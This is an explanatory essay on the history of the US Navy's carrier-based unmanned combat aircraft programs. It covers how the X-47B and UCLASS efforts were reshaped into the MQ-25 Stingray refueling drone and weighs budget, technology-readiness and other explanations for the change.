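# Why autonomous combat aircraft programs were repurposed toward support roles

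## How the Navy's strike drone became a tanker

From 1999 to 2016, the United States Navy worked toward an unmanned combat aircraft that could fly from aircraft carriers, attack targets in defended airspace and return for further missions. It tested the idea with an experimental jet, the X-47B, which landed itself on a carrier in July 2013. In February 2016, the Department of Defense dropped the operational aircraft that was supposed to follow and proposed an unmanned tanker to refuel other aircraft in flight. The Navy named the tanker the MQ-25 Stingray in July 2016, and Boeing later won the contract to build it.

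Refueling is a support role, as are surveillance, jamming and relaying signals. A drone in a support role helps crewed aircraft fight but leaves the attacking to them. Why the Navy ended up with such a drone is still disputed. The order of events matters to the answer because different officials changed the program's purpose several times.

### What the Navy wanted from a drone

A carrier air wing is the set of aircraft that one carrier takes to sea. In *Range, Persistence, Stealth, and Networking*, Ehrhard and Work (2008) expected the standard wing of 2010 to have 44 F/A-18 strike fighters (crewed jets that can both bomb and fight other aircraft), four or five jamming aircraft, four or five flying radar stations, and some helicopters and transports, but no dedicated tanker. The Navy was retiring its S-3 Vikings, which had doubled as tankers, and the Super Hornet, the newest F/A-18, took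 over the job with extra fuel tanks and a hose. Super Hornets flew more than 400 refueling missions in the Iraq campaign that began in 2003. Using them as tankers left the wing with fewer aircraft available for attack.

Range was the wing's other weakness. In their study for a Washington think tank, Thomas Ehrhard and Robert Work judged the wing best suited to targets between 200 and 450 nautical miles (370 to 830 kilometers) from the ship, and they put the practical limit for a crew in a fighter cockpit at about ten hours. China was developing missiles that could hit a carrier from much farther away. One of them, the DF-21D, had a range of 1,850 kilometers, according to a 2016 article by Keith Button in Aerospace America. A Super Hornet could attack a target about 930 kilometers away and return without refueling, and the F-35C, the Navy's new crewed stealth fighter, could do the same at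 about 1,110 kilometers. A carrier that stayed out of the missile's range would therefore be too far away for its aircraft to reach their targets unless they refueled in flight.

A drone seemed to offer a solution. Engineers estimated that the X-47B would have an unrefueled combat radius of about 1,500 nautical miles (2,800 kilometers), meaning it could fly that far and return on the fuel it took off with. With no pilot to tire, it could stay up for 50 hours or more by refueling in the air. Ehrhard and Work imagined a carrier at Pearl Harbor launching a flight of drones during a crisis over Taiwan. The drones would refuel twice, reach the strait in just over ten hours and patrol it for another six before needing more fuel, while the ship would still be days away. These projections, made before the aircraft had flown, explain why some people regarded the carrier drone as far more than a convenience.

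Such a drone could do two broad kinds of work. Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) means finding and watching things with cameras, radar and radio receivers. Strike means attacking targets on land or at sea, and precision strike means doing so with guided weapons. Suppression of enemy air defenses, which falls between the two, means destroying or jamming the radars and missile launchers that threaten other aircraft. Jamming alone is called electronic attack.

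How much danger a drone faces depends on the airspace. Permissive airspace has no working enemy air defenses, so a slow drone can circle there for a day without much danger. Contested airspace has working radars, missiles or fighters, and planners grade it from "low-end contested" through "highly contested" to "denied." To survive at the upper end, an aircraft needs stealth, which means a shape and materials that make it hard for radar to detect. Ehrhard and Work argued that the only proven way to get stealth from every side, against both search radars and the radars that guide missiles, is to remove upright surfaces such as tail fins. A tailless aircraft has to approach a carrier with its nose high, and a human pilot would have trouble seeing the deck over the nose. An unmanned aircraft avoids that problem, so on a carrier the case for stealth and the case for leaving out the pilot supported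 each other.

An unmanned aircraft may be flown by people or by software. A Predator drone's crew controls it from a ground station over a data link. Autonomy is an aircraft's ability to carry out a task using its own software, and it has to be judged task by task, since an aircraft may land itself but still depend on a person to choose its target. In August 2004, one controller on the ground supervised Boeing's two X-45A test drones in flight. In February 2005, as Ehrhard and Work recount, the drones' software chose which of the two had the right weapon, position and fuel to attack a target that had appeared unexpectedly. The Navy later described its planned carrier drone more modestly, as "semi-autonomous," in the *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2014) that explained its research spending on the aircraft to Congress.

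Requirements are the official list of what a new weapon must be able to do. *Navy Unmanned Aerial Refueling System* (2017), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the usual process for setting them. A military service first writes an Initial Capabilities Document, which identifies something the armed forces cannot do and recommends solutions. Analysts then compare the costs and benefits of those solutions. Next, the service writes a Capability Development Document for its preferred solution, with a short list of "key performance parameters" that the product must meet. Officers in the service and the wider Pentagon review the drafts, and the Joint Requirements Oversight Council (JROC), a panel of senior officers from across the services, approves them. The Pentagon can then commit to a development contract. The wording of these documents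 can determine an aircraft's shape and price. For example, if they call for a "survivable" aircraft in "highly contested" airspace, the designers have to make it stealthy.

### The mission list grows, 1999 to 2006

*History of the Navy UCLASS Program Requirements* (Gertler, 2015) is the best public guide to how the Navy's requirements changed. Jeremiah Gertler, a military aviation specialist at the Congressional Research Service, prepared it from open sources at Congress's request and warned that classified documents might differ in detail. The table below simplifies his table and adds a last row, based on GAO's description of the tanker, to extend the sequence to 2016.

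| Program and date | Missions | Airspace |
|---|---|---|
| N-UCAV, 1999 | ISR | Protected |
| J-UCAS, 2003 | ISR, precision strike, suppression of air defenses, electronic attack | Deep, denied enemy territory |
| N-UCAS, 2006 | ISR, precision strike, suppression of air defenses | High-threat areas |
| UCLASS initial requirement, 2011 | ISR, precision strike; possibly suppression of air defenses and electronic attack | Highly contested |
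| UCLASS draft request to industry, 2014 | ISR, counterterrorism | Uncontested, with light strike in permissive to low-end contested airspace |
| Tanker, 2016 | Refueling, some ISR | Permissive |

In 1999 the Navy and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more speculative technology, began research on a naval unmanned combat air vehicle, or N-UCAV. The Air Force had a separate project with DARPA and wanted its drone to attack enemy air defenses, a job in which it had lost many crews over Vietnam. The Navy planned to keep using crewed aircraft for that job. It wanted its drone to enter defended airspace undetected before an attack and find targets for the piloted jets that followed. Gertler considered this a fairly small niche. Northrop Grumman built a test aircraft, the X-47A, at its own expense and flew it once, in February 2003.

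It is unclear how long the niche stayed small. *Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle*, an entry on the same program by Pentagon officials, lists strike and the suppression of air defenses among its missions, alongside penetrating reconnaissance. It gives an endurance goal of 12 hours and dates the start of the technology program to February 2000. The first row of the table probably fits the Navy's initial idea better than it fits the whole project.

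The Air Force and Navy drone projects had much in common, and on December 31, 2002, the Office of the Secretary of Defense ordered the services to combine them. The resulting Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems program, or J-UCAS, began in October 2003 under DARPA's direction. It covered every mission that either service wanted: suppression of air defenses, electronic attack, precision strike and surveillance, all deep inside enemy territory. According to AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and electronics, suppression and electronic attack had the highest priority, followed by persistent surveillance and then deep strike. DARPA and the services planned to have 14 prototypes ready for a two-year assessment starting in 2007.

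The aircraft grew along with the list. Early planners had wanted something cheap enough to lose, and Michael Francis, who directed the joint program, compared the original idea to a styrofoam cup. In *Navy Unmanned Combat Air System Demonstration* (Brasel, 2006), Captain Rich Brasel, the Navy's program manager, put the X-47A at 5,000 pounds and Boeing's X-45A at 12,000. The versions that the joint program planned next, the X-47B and the X-45C, came to 42,000 and 36,000 pounds. They weighed as much as a large fighter and were too big to treat as disposable.

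Even at this high point, the Navy leaned toward reconnaissance over strike. Ehrhard and Work quote an admiral who said in 2005, "Our whole strategy is focused on ISR." In a planning document that year, naval aviation leaders expected a reconnaissance version in the fleet by 2015 and a version for strike and air-defense suppression by 2020. These statements are evidence against the view that the Navy later retreated from a bomber it had always wanted.

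J-UCAS lasted little more than two years. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* records that Congress cut the Air Force's funding for it by almost half in fiscal year 2005, and that the Pentagon moved the program's money from DARPA to the Air Force in December 2004. In the Quadrennial Defense Review of February 2006, a strategy document sent to Congress every four years, the Secretary of Defense ended the joint program and told the Air Force to work on a new bomber and the Navy to develop "an unmanned longer-range carrier-based aircraft capable of being air-refueled." Ten years later, the Navy's planned drone became a tanker.

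### A Navy program, and a requirement for defended airspace

The Navy now ran the project alone, as the Navy Unmanned Combat Air System (N-UCAS). The aircraft had to work on a carrier, but its job was otherwise much the same as the joint aircraft's. It was meant to penetrate high-threat areas for surveillance and strike, and to suppress air defenses. *Unmanned Combat Air Systems*, a Pentagon briefing (Weatherington, 2006), showed about $1.8 billion in planned research funding for fiscal years 2007 to 2011.

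Most of the work went into a demonstration. The Navy wanted to test whether a tailless, unmanned jet could take off from a carrier, land on one and move about a crowded deck, and in August 2007 it gave Northrop Grumman a $635.8 million contract to build two X-47Bs. The demonstration eventually cost more than $1.4 billion. It had no mission requirements, and Brasel had stated the previous summer that the Navy did not intend the test system for operational use. People who later asked why the Navy did not arm the X-47B tended to overlook this.

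Brasel's briefing also differs from the table, where Gertler's entry for 2006 lists precision strike and air-defense suppression, in line with the Pentagon's public descriptions. Brasel's development roadmap listed persistent ISR and only "some strike capability" for the operational aircraft that might follow the demonstration, and left better strike performance to a later upgrade. He labelled even these attributes "possible." The office that ran the program therefore seems to have held a narrower view of it than the official mission list, six years before the written requirement shrank.

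The operational aircraft became a separate program around 2010 and 2011, called the Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike system, or UCLASS. On June 9, 2011, the Joint Requirements Oversight Council approved its Initial Capabilities Document, which called for "a persistent, survivable carrier-based Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance and precision strike asset." The aircraft had to stay airborne for a long time and survive enemy defenses. The Navy wanted it to fill a gap in surveillance from the sea and to operate in highly contested areas, against integrated air defenses and anti-ship missiles.

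The Navy also needed refueling aircraft, though hardly anyone outside the service paid attention to that need. GAO's timeline of the program traces the demand for refueling from carriers to March 2000, when the Navy wrote it into the plans for the Super Hornet. In July 2011, a month after the JROC approved UCLASS, the Navy finished an assessment that forecast a shortage of refueling aircraft in the mid-2020s, when it expected the Super Hornets to retire. At that point, the Navy was documenting the refueling need separately from UCLASS.

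### December 2012: from strike to surveillance

The strike requirement lasted eighteen months. On December 19, 2012, while preparing the fiscal year 2014 budget, the JROC issued two memoranda that changed the purpose of UCLASS. According to GAO's summary, the Navy was to focus on a timely and affordable system for surveillance and precision strike from the sea in a permissive environment, whereas the 2011 document had specified a highly contested one. The council made affordability the first priority, and the Pentagon capped the aircraft's cost.

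The U.S. Navy described the same memoranda more broadly in its budget papers. The aircraft would support missions ranging from "permissive counter-terrorism operations" through low-end contested environments to "enabling capabilities for high-end denied operations." An aircraft can "enable" an attack on a defended target from a safe distance, for instance by relaying data, so the last phrase need not be a remnant of the 2011 idea, though it sounds like one. Gertler saw a large change that heavily favored surveillance in permissive airspace, and the request the Navy later drafted for industry supports his interpretation.

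Refueling first appeared in the drone program's own documents in the spring of 2013. In March, the Navy finished comparing alternatives, chose UCLASS as the best way to meet the permissive-airspace requirement, and considered whether the aircraft might also serve as a tanker one day. The draft requirements that Navy leaders approved in April included refueling as a "growth capability," which the service could add later. In August, the Navy gave Boeing, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman $15 million each for preliminary designs.

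On April 17, 2014, the Navy issued a draft request for proposals, which tells companies what to offer. (Gertler's table dates this stage to 2013.) The text was classified, but Rear Admiral Mathias Winter described its aims in public. The system was to maintain two surveillance orbits around the clock over uncontested airspace, each with several aircraft rotating so that one was always on station. The drone would also carry light weapons for targets it came across on patrol. Winter promised that the design would leave room for growth into contested airspace. Navy Secretary Ray Mabus had gone further in January 2014, writing that the "end state" was an autonomous aircraft capable of precision strike in a contested environment, with electronic warfare and refueling among its possible later tasks.

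Whether such promises could be kept depended on engineering. A designer can leave space for a better radar or another weapon, but a later upgrade will not give all-round stealth to an airframe that gets its endurance from long wings and an ordinary tail. Members of Congress discussed the matter in July 2014, and the House Armed Services Committee published the transcript as *Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike (UCLASS) Requirements Assessment* (2015).

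### Three camps and a pause

By then the Pentagon was divided over what the drone should be. After his 2008 study, Robert Work served as undersecretary of the Navy and then as deputy secretary of defense. He later told Jan Tegler of Aerospace America that the argument had gone on for six years among "three competing schools of thought."

The deep-strike camp wanted a very expensive, long-range aircraft that could get through sophisticated defenses and attack, with some reconnaissance as a secondary task. Work did not name its members, but some argued for it publicly. Senator John McCain, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote to the Secretary of Defense in March 2015 that a carrier drone should be able to operate against medium-to-high-level threats with 1,800 kilograms of weapons, and should fly several times as far and as long as existing carrier aircraft. The House Armed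 Services Committee also pressed for strike. Jerry Hendrix, a retired Navy captain at the Center for a New American Security, argued for a stealthy successor to the X-47B with a radius of more than 2,780 kilometers. Gary Roughead, the Navy's top officer from 2007 to 2011, made the same argument in less detail. He had since joined the board of Northrop Grumman, which built the X-47B, so he had a potential conflict of interest. Work himself had belonged to this camp when he and Ehrhard wrote in 2008.

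The counterterrorism camp wanted a less stealthy aircraft with even longer range that could hunt "high-value targets" around the world. Work placed the Obama White House in this camp. He did not explain the White House's reasons, but a drone that flies from a carrier needs no permission from a host country, which is an obvious attraction for that kind of mission.

The third camp wanted a better picture of the carrier's surroundings, from a drone that would operate apart from the crewed aircraft. Work described this as the Navy's own view. That oversimplifies, because Mabus, the Navy's civilian head, had made strike in contested airspace the eventual goal, and Roughead had run the service. But Work's description fits the admiral's 2005 remark and Brasel's roadmap, and two permanent surveillance orbits would have suited this camp well.

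Work was recalling a dispute he had settled himself, so his description of the three camps is a participant's account, but the documents broadly support it. The 2011 requirement is close to what the deep-strike camp wanted. The 2014 draft request looks like a compromise between the other two camps, because it named counterterrorism as a mission and called for long endurance over undefended areas. None of the three camps, as Work described them, was asking for a tanker.

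The disagreement eventually stopped the program. In December 2014 the Pentagon began a review of all its airborne surveillance programs, including UCLASS. The immediate result was that the request for fiscal year 2016 fell from a planned $668.7 million to $134.7 million, according to the U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2015). About $20 million of that was for the aircraft, down from $259 million the year before. Work on control stations and changes to the carriers continued.

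In May 2015 GAO's *Unmanned Carrier-Based Aircraft System* reported that the program was waiting for a decision on whether the aircraft would mainly do surveillance, with a limited strike role, or mainly strike, with limited surveillance. The main contract had slipped by about three years, to fiscal year 2017. GAO added that the four companies had drawn their designs for the surveillance mission, so if strike won, the Navy would probably have to revisit the designs, the technologies and the budget.

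Work on refueling continued while UCLASS was stalled. In April 2015 the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organization that works for the Navy, compared ways to refuel aircraft from carriers. In August 2015 the JROC approved a separate statement of needs for the aircraft that would eventually replace the Super Hornet, and that statement included refueling in the mid-2020s. This gave anyone trying to break the deadlock over UCLASS another approved mission to consider.

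### Early 2016: from surveillance to refueling

Work made the decision in late 2015, in coordination with the Navy. He concluded that more F-35Cs would bring stealth to the carriers sooner than a new drone could, and that a tanker was an unmanned aircraft the Navy could afford. In January 2016 the Office of the Secretary of Defense halted UCLASS and directed the Navy to develop a carrier-based unmanned aircraft that would mainly refuel other aircraft and do some surveillance in permissive airspace. The change became public in February with the fiscal year 2017 budget. Button reported that it surprised even the congressional committees that oversee defense spending.

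GAO's *Unmanned Carrier-Based Aircraft System* (2016) called this a shift in the focus of the mission. The Navy had planned to invest over $3 billion in UCLASS through fiscal year 2022. It now planned to invest a little over $2 billion in the tanker from 2017 through 2021. The periods differ, so the gap is only a rough measure of what the Pentagon saved.

Officials gave up the drone's stealth sooner than its weapons. Breaking Defense's *Good-Bye, UCLASS; Hello, Unmanned Tanker, More F-35Cs In 2017 Budget* (2016) reported that the tanker would be about the size of a Super Hornet, with no stealth and no weapons. The outlet then corrected the point about weapons, because the Navy had said at its budget briefing that the drone would have "limited strike" capability. Rear Admiral William Lescher, who gave the briefing, called UCLASS "a much more aggressive increment of capability" than its replacement.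 A Pentagon expert who spoke to Button later in 2016 expected strike and stealth to be options that the Navy could take up after test flights had begun. When the JROC approved the tanker's requirements in July 2017, it insisted on two abilities, operating from a carrier and refueling other aircraft.

The aircraft's name changed nearly as often as its mission. The Navy first announced the tanker as the Carrier-Based Aerial-Refueling System, or CBARS. AIN's *U.S. Navy Readies Requirements for Unmanned MQ-25 Stingray* (2016) traced the designation from RAQ-25, in which R and A stand for reconnaissance and attack, to MQ-XX and then MQ-25, in which M stands for multi-mission. The Navy told AIN that the new letters better covered what it expected the aircraft to do. It made the name MQ-25A Stingray official in July 2016.

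The program shrank in two steps. In December 2012 the JROC decided that the drone would not operate in defended airspace, which turned it from a strike aircraft into a surveillance aircraft with a few weapons. In January 2016 the Secretary of Defense's office replaced surveillance with refueling as the main task. Work therefore chose the tanker over a surveillance drone, although the deep-strike camp still hoped to reverse the 2012 decision. Because that decision had already cut the drone out of a major war, an explanation of the program's change has to cover 2012 as well as the events of 2015 and 2016. The wording that the Pentagon released for both decisions covers missions, airspace, schedule and cost. It does not mention any limit on what the aircraft's software might decide, though much of the paperwork remains classified.

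There are four competing explanations for why the Navy's strike drone became a tanker. The first is that the Pentagon could not afford a stealthy drone on top of the crewed aircraft it had already chosen. The second is that the aircraft and its software were not ready for combat against modern defenses. Some critics offer a third, that the pilots who run naval aviation were reluctant to hand over its central mission. The fourth is concern over who would be accountable for an attack by a machine.

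## The case that money decided it

The official explanation for the tanker is that the Navy could not afford a stealthy strike drone as well as the crewed stealth fighter it was already buying. Robert Work, who made the decision, gave the fullest account of it to Aerospace America after he left office. He agreed that having a strike drone "would be good," but said of the Pentagon's budgets, "I don't know how another program fits in."

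### Work's reasoning in late 2015

Work first asked what the carriers needed. Members of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and officials from the Navy and the Pentagon all said stealth. He then asked how soon a new program could give them a strike drone at least as stealthy as the F-35C. They told him it would take longer than speeding up purchases of the F-35C, so he chose to buy F-35Cs faster. He also decided to look into Boeing's proposal for an improved Super Hornet, with extra fuel tanks molded to its body to give it the range to operate alongside the F-35C.

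This dealt with stealth but left open what the Navy's first carrier drone should do. Work wanted "an unmanned system that we could afford." A tanker would cost much less than a drone built to get through modern air defenses, and it would free the F/A-18s being used to refuel other aircraft. It would also make unmanned aircraft part of a carrier's daily routine. The Navy could move on to more ambitious drones later, "when and if the time was right and the money was there."

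An unnamed senior defense official gave the same reasons at the time, telling Breaking Defense in February 2016 that the carriers needed more stealth by the early 2020s, too soon for an all-new aircraft. The F-35C was already flying and in early production, while the strike drone was still in the design stage. The official said the Pentagon would certainly have liked an unmanned bomber on its carriers, but added, "We don't have enough money."

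Work's argument relies on both a deadline and a budget. He preferred the F-35C because it was the quickest source of stealth, and the deadline would have been a reason to choose it even if money had been plentiful. Only the budget explains why the Pentagon did not also develop a stealthy drone for the 2030s.

The deadline argument also depends on the Navy's decision in December 2012 to change its 2011 requirement. By the time Work asked his question, the Navy had spent three years planning a surveillance drone for undefended airspace. If it had kept the 2011 requirement, a stealthy aircraft might have been much further along. The money explanation therefore also has to explain why the Navy made that change.

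### The cost cap of 2012

The documents support the money explanation well in the case of the Navy's program. When the JROC made affordability the program's first priority, the Navy turned it into a key performance parameter. Gertler quotes the Pentagon's wording, which set a $150 million limit on the recurring flyaway cost of the aircraft needed to keep one surveillance orbit going 600 nautical miles (1,110 kilometers) from the ship. Flyaway cost covers building an aircraft, but not earlier research or later upkeep.

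The limit covered all the aircraft rotating through the orbit, so each could cost $75 million if two were enough, or $50 million if the Navy needed three. *Department of the Navy's Aviation Programs*, a joint statement to the Senate by Grosklags, Davis and Manazir (2016), lists a request of $184.9 million for two Super Hornets in fiscal year 2017. That is about $92 million each, although the request may have covered more than flyaway cost. So the Navy was asking for a long-endurance carrier drone at a lower price than a crewed fighter without full stealth. The Pentagon also acknowledged that development money was limited, which pushed companies to offer technology they already had.

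In August 2013, Dyke Weatherington, the Pentagon's director of unmanned warfare and surveillance, attributed the drone's reduced strike capability to fiscal realities. Gertler also judged that the change "appeared to be budget-driven."

The timing is also consistent with a budget explanation. Two months after the JROC approved the strike requirement in 2011, Congress passed the Budget Control Act, which capped defense spending for a decade. Grosklags and his colleagues told the Senate that the Navy and Marine Corps received $30 billion less than they had requested over fiscal years 2013 to 2016. Drone funding fell especially sharply, by almost half in two years. Weatherington said in *Pentagon Plans for Cuts to Drone Budgets* (2014) that funds for unmanned aircraft had dropped by about 24 percent from 2012 to 2013 and by another 30 percent the following year.

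*Reduced capability leaves UCLASS vulnerable to budget axe* gave a rival account of the 2012 change. It cited anonymous sources who said that Admiral James Winnefeld, the head of the JROC, had weakened the drone's specifications, and some of them suggested he did so at the White House's request. The article called his motive unclear, but the claims match Work's later recollection that the White House wanted a drone for hunting terrorists. The cost cap also gives them some support. The Navy set it per surveillance orbit, so it had evidently settled on surveillance as the main job by then. A tight budget alone does not explain why officials gave up stealth rather than endurance.

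Reducing the drone's abilities also made the program easier to cancel. The same article reported that many people had begun to question whether the program was needed, and that some in the Navy thought the service might sacrifice it when budgets shrank.

### How much the tanker saved

The planned saving on development was smaller than the official explanation suggests. GAO listed these yearly sums for the tanker, then called CBARS, in place of the $3 billion or more once planned for UCLASS.

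| Fiscal year | Planned CBARS investment ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 89 |
| 2018 | 349 |
| 2019 | 544 |
| 2020 | 646 |
| 2021 | 532 |
| Total | 2,160 |

The tanker and UCLASS development plans may have cost about the same, although these figures show a saving of at least $840 million. Vice Admiral Joseph Mulloy, who oversaw the Navy's budget planning, told USNI News that the tanker program, CBARS, could also draw on $434 million that Congress had provided for carrier drones in fiscal year 2016, and that this was one reason the Navy had asked for so little in 2017. Adding that sum brings the tanker total to about $2.6 billion. The tanker plan also stops a year before the UCLASS plan, and one more year at the 2021 level would bring the total to $3.1 billion. An exact comparison is impossible because GAO does not say in which year its UCLASS figure begins.

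That does not refute Work, because the $3 billion was meant for a surveillance drone, and he was comparing the tanker's cost with that of a stealthy strike drone the Pentagon never began. Neither he nor the official who spoke to Breaking Defense estimated the strike drone's cost. Their claim that it would have been far more expensive is believable, but outsiders cannot check how much more.

The Navy did try to make the tanker a simpler program. Vice Admiral Paul Grosklags, who ran the Naval Air Systems Command, said his staff had cut thousands of binding specifications to a couple of hundred and planned to use dozens of people instead of the usual hundreds. Mulloy wanted the aircraft to do "more refueling, a little bit of ISR, weapons later." The work on control stations and on fitting out the carriers stayed mostly the same, and Mulloy expected it to serve any later unmanned aircraft. USNI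 Blog's *UCLASS*, a post defending the tanker as a prudent first step, quotes a defense official who described the system for moving a drone on, off and around a carrier as the most expensive part of the development. If that was right, much of the money spent on the tanker also paid for work that an armed successor could use.

### What a tanker buys

Admiral John Richardson, the Navy's top officer, defended the tanker at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, in February 2016. He said it would ease the burden on a Super Hornet fleet that already had readiness problems (USNI News, *CNO*, 2016).

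About one in four carrier F-18s was serving as a tanker, according to *The Navy's Incredible Shrinking Drone*, an article from POGO, a group that monitors government spending. In the standard wing of 44 strike fighters, that would be 11 aircraft, leaving 33 for other missions. An unmanned tanker that took over the whole job would return all 11 to combat duty, giving the wing a third more aircraft for attack or defense without adding fighters to the ship.

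The gain would be smaller if POGO's figure includes every aircraft that takes a turn at refueling. If refueling took up only one fighter in eight, for instance, the wing would gain about 14 percent.

The gain was attractive because the Navy was short of fighters. Rear Admiral Michael Manazir told a House Armed Services Committee hearing on February 4, 2016, published as *Naval Strike Fighters* (2016), that the Navy needed two to three more squadrons of Super Hornets. Three squadrons came to about 35 aircraft. The Navy had ten air wings and wanted to disband one, according to the committee's *Carrier Air Wing and the Future of Naval Aviation* (2016). If each of the nine remaining wings gained 11 fighters, the total would be 99, nearly three times the shortfall, and even half that number would exceed it. But the Navy would never see the full benefit at once, because most carriers are not at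 sea at any given moment.

Purchase price alone did not clearly favor the tanker over more Super Hornets. POGO cites informal estimates of about $100 million per tanker, or $7.2 billion for the 72 that the Navy wanted. At the 2017 price, 99 more Super Hornets would have cost about $9.2 billion, and half as many about $4.6 billion. The tanker was the cheaper way to put more fighters into combat only if refueling took up more than about one in five fighters. This comparison is rough because the 72 tankers presumably include some for training and repair, and because it omits the crews, deck space and flying hours that extra fighters would need. A 2015 study by the Center for Naval Analyses found that an adapted UCLASS would be more capable and cost-effective as a tanker than four other aircraft, but USNI News did not list additional Super Hornets among the alternatives.

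The tanker also would not have given the Navy the reach it had hoped to get from a strike drone. POGO estimated that refueling would extend the fighters' range by about half, to some 700 miles (1,130 kilometers), still well short of the 1,850-kilometer range of China's DF-21D missile. Fighters from a carrier outside the missile's range would therefore have had to refuel more than once.

### A shortage of money or a choice of priorities

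Critics could point out that the Pentagon had money for other combat aircraft. On December 14, 2015, Defense Secretary Ash Carter ordered the Navy to buy only 40 Littoral Combat Ships, which are small warships, instead of the 52 it wanted. Breaking Defense's *Navy Fights For 52 LCS After SecDef Cuts To 40* (2015) reported that he meant to spend the savings on 31 more F-35Cs, an unspecified number of Super Hornets, missiles, and other things. Carter also added $1.7 billion to the Navy's budget over five years. Bryan Clark, a former aide to the Navy's top officer, estimated that cutting the ships would free up about $6 billion, twice the planned investment in UCLASS.

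The published budget favored crewed aircraft too, though less than Carter's memo did. The Navy Department planned to buy 13 more F-35s for the Navy and Marine Corps over five years than it had planned a year earlier. The U.S. Navy's *Department of the Navy Releases Fiscal Year 2017 Budget Proposal* (2016) also lists 21 additional F-18s between 2016 and 2018. The previous year's plan had included no new Super Hornets. For fiscal year 2017 alone, the department requested $4.6 billion to develop and buy F-35s, more than twice what it intended to invest in the tanker over five years.

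Congress offered more money for a carrier drone than the Pentagon wanted. The Navy requested $134.7 million for UCLASS in fiscal year 2016. Lawmakers added $300 million, which brought the program's funding that year to $434.7 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics (2016). The Pentagon ended the program a few weeks later.

POGO suspects a financial motive, arguing that an unarmed drone was convenient for people in the Navy who liked things as they were, because it removed a competitor for the money going to the F-18, the F-35 and their successor. Seth Cropsey of the Hudson Institute objected to reasoning from the budget at all. When a congressman asked him how many carriers the country needed, he replied that the nation limits its own security when it starts from what it can afford, a point that applies equally well to drones.

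Work told critics who wanted him to cancel the F-35C and build the drone that the Navy had to get stealth onto its carriers as fast as it could, and that the F-35C was the fastest way. The fighter shortage gave him another reason. According to Manazir, the Navy was wearing out 35 to 39 aircraft a year without replacing enough of them. A new fighter could join a squadron within a few years, while money spent on a strike drone in 2017 would have paid for engineering and left the squadrons just as short of aircraft.

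Tight budgets had also reduced purchases of crewed aircraft. A year earlier the Navy had cut its planned F-35C purchases by almost a third, as Bill Sweetman reported in Aerospace Daily, and Manazir told the House that it had done so "for fiscal reasons." The Congressional Research Service's *FY2017 Defense Budget Request* found that that year's savings fell mainly on aircraft purchases. The Navy was to receive only four F-35s in 2017. If the Pentagon had simply been protecting pilots' jets from competition, it probably would not have cut purchases of them this much.

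The extra $300 million from Congress was also less useful than it looks. Development costs climb as a program matures, and even the modest tanker's annual cost was due to rise from $89 million in its first year to $646 million in its fourth. Senator Mazie Hirono noted in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Navy and Marine Corps Aviation Programs* (2016) that the spending caps, which Congress had briefly relaxed, would return in full in 2018. A stealthy drone begun in 2016 would therefore have needed the most money around the time the caps returned.

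These replies make a strong case for buying F-35Cs first, but they don't explain as well why the Pentagon set aside nothing, at least publicly, for a strike drone in the 2030s. The official who spoke to Breaking Defense said the department needed more time to decide where to go with unmanned strike, and hinted that some of its work on unmanned systems would not be visible in the budget. "No money" therefore probably meant that none was left after more urgent purchases. The shortage was real and forced officials to rank their needs. They ranked a stealthy carrier drone below crewed fighters, perhaps partly because they doubted the technology or were loyal to piloted aircraft.

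### What the explanation predicts

If money decided it, the Pentagon should have cut expensive features and kept cheap ones, even if they were controversial. That is roughly what happened in early 2016, when officials gave up stealth but still talked about adding a limited strike capability later. Armed drones should also do better when they cost much less than a crewed fighter, or when a service has no crewed stealth aircraft ready to buy instead.

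The clearest test of the budget explanation is what the Navy builds once its budget grows. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told the House in February 2016 that the tanker would be good news if it led to an armed carrier drone, and bad news if it marked a turn away from unmanned deep strike. He worried that the Navy would take so long to buy the tanker and get comfortable with it that 25 years could pass without real progress. Work himself was surprised when the Navy set 2026 as the date for the tanker to enter service, a date it has since missed. If his account is right, the Navy should return to a carrier strike drone when it has the money and the experience, so if it has both and still does not build one, money was not the main obstacle.

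## The case that the technology was not ready

The Pentagon may have ranked a stealthy carrier drone below crewed fighters because nobody had shown that such a drone would work in combat. By 2016 the Navy had good evidence that an unmanned jet could operate from a carrier, but little evidence that one could get past modern air defenses, find a target that had moved, and attack it while an enemy jammed its radio links. A tanker that stays in undefended airspace needs none of those combat abilities. If this explanation is right, officials gave the drone the most useful job that existing technology could do.

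### What a strike drone has to do

A strike mission combines several tasks, and success at one is weak evidence about the others.

| Task | Shown by 2016 | Not shown by 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch and landing on a moving deck | The X-47B did both using its own software | Daily flying by a whole squadron over months at sea |
| Taxiing among people and aircraft | Deck crew steered the X-47B by remote control | Taxiing by the aircraft's own software |
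| Refueling in flight | The X-47B took fuel from a tanker in 2015 | Repeated refueling on long combat missions |
| Surviving air defenses | The X-47B flew with a stealthy shape | Stealth coatings and jammers on a carrier drone |
| Finding targets that move | In a 2005 test, software chose which of two X-45As should attack a surprise target | Finding and identifying such a target with a carrier drone's own sensors |
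| Acting when the data link is jammed | The X-47B flew without a person steering it | Completing an attack under jamming |

Landing on a ship is difficult, but the ship and its crew work to help the aircraft. The ship can transmit its position, the deck crew follows set procedures, and the Navy can wait for better weather. An enemy, by contrast, hides its missile launchers, switches its radars on and off, and jams radio links. Engineers can test a landing many times before they trust it, but can only estimate what an enemy will do.

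Moving targets and jammed links are harder to handle together than separately. A drone given a bridge's coordinates before takeoff can attack the bridge even if it loses contact with its controllers. But a mobile missile launcher may have driven away by the time the drone arrives, so a person or the drone's software has to find it again and distinguish it from other vehicles, such as fuel trucks. A person on the ship needs a working link to receive the drone's pictures, while the software has to recognize launchers reliably in conditions its designers may not have foreseen.

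The Air Force's early plans did not solve this problem. GAO reported in June 2003 that the Air Force wanted a drone that could fly itself from takeoff to landing, with people still involved in choosing targets, releasing weapons and assessing the damage. If jamming cut such an aircraft off from its controllers, it could keep flying but could not attack new targets.

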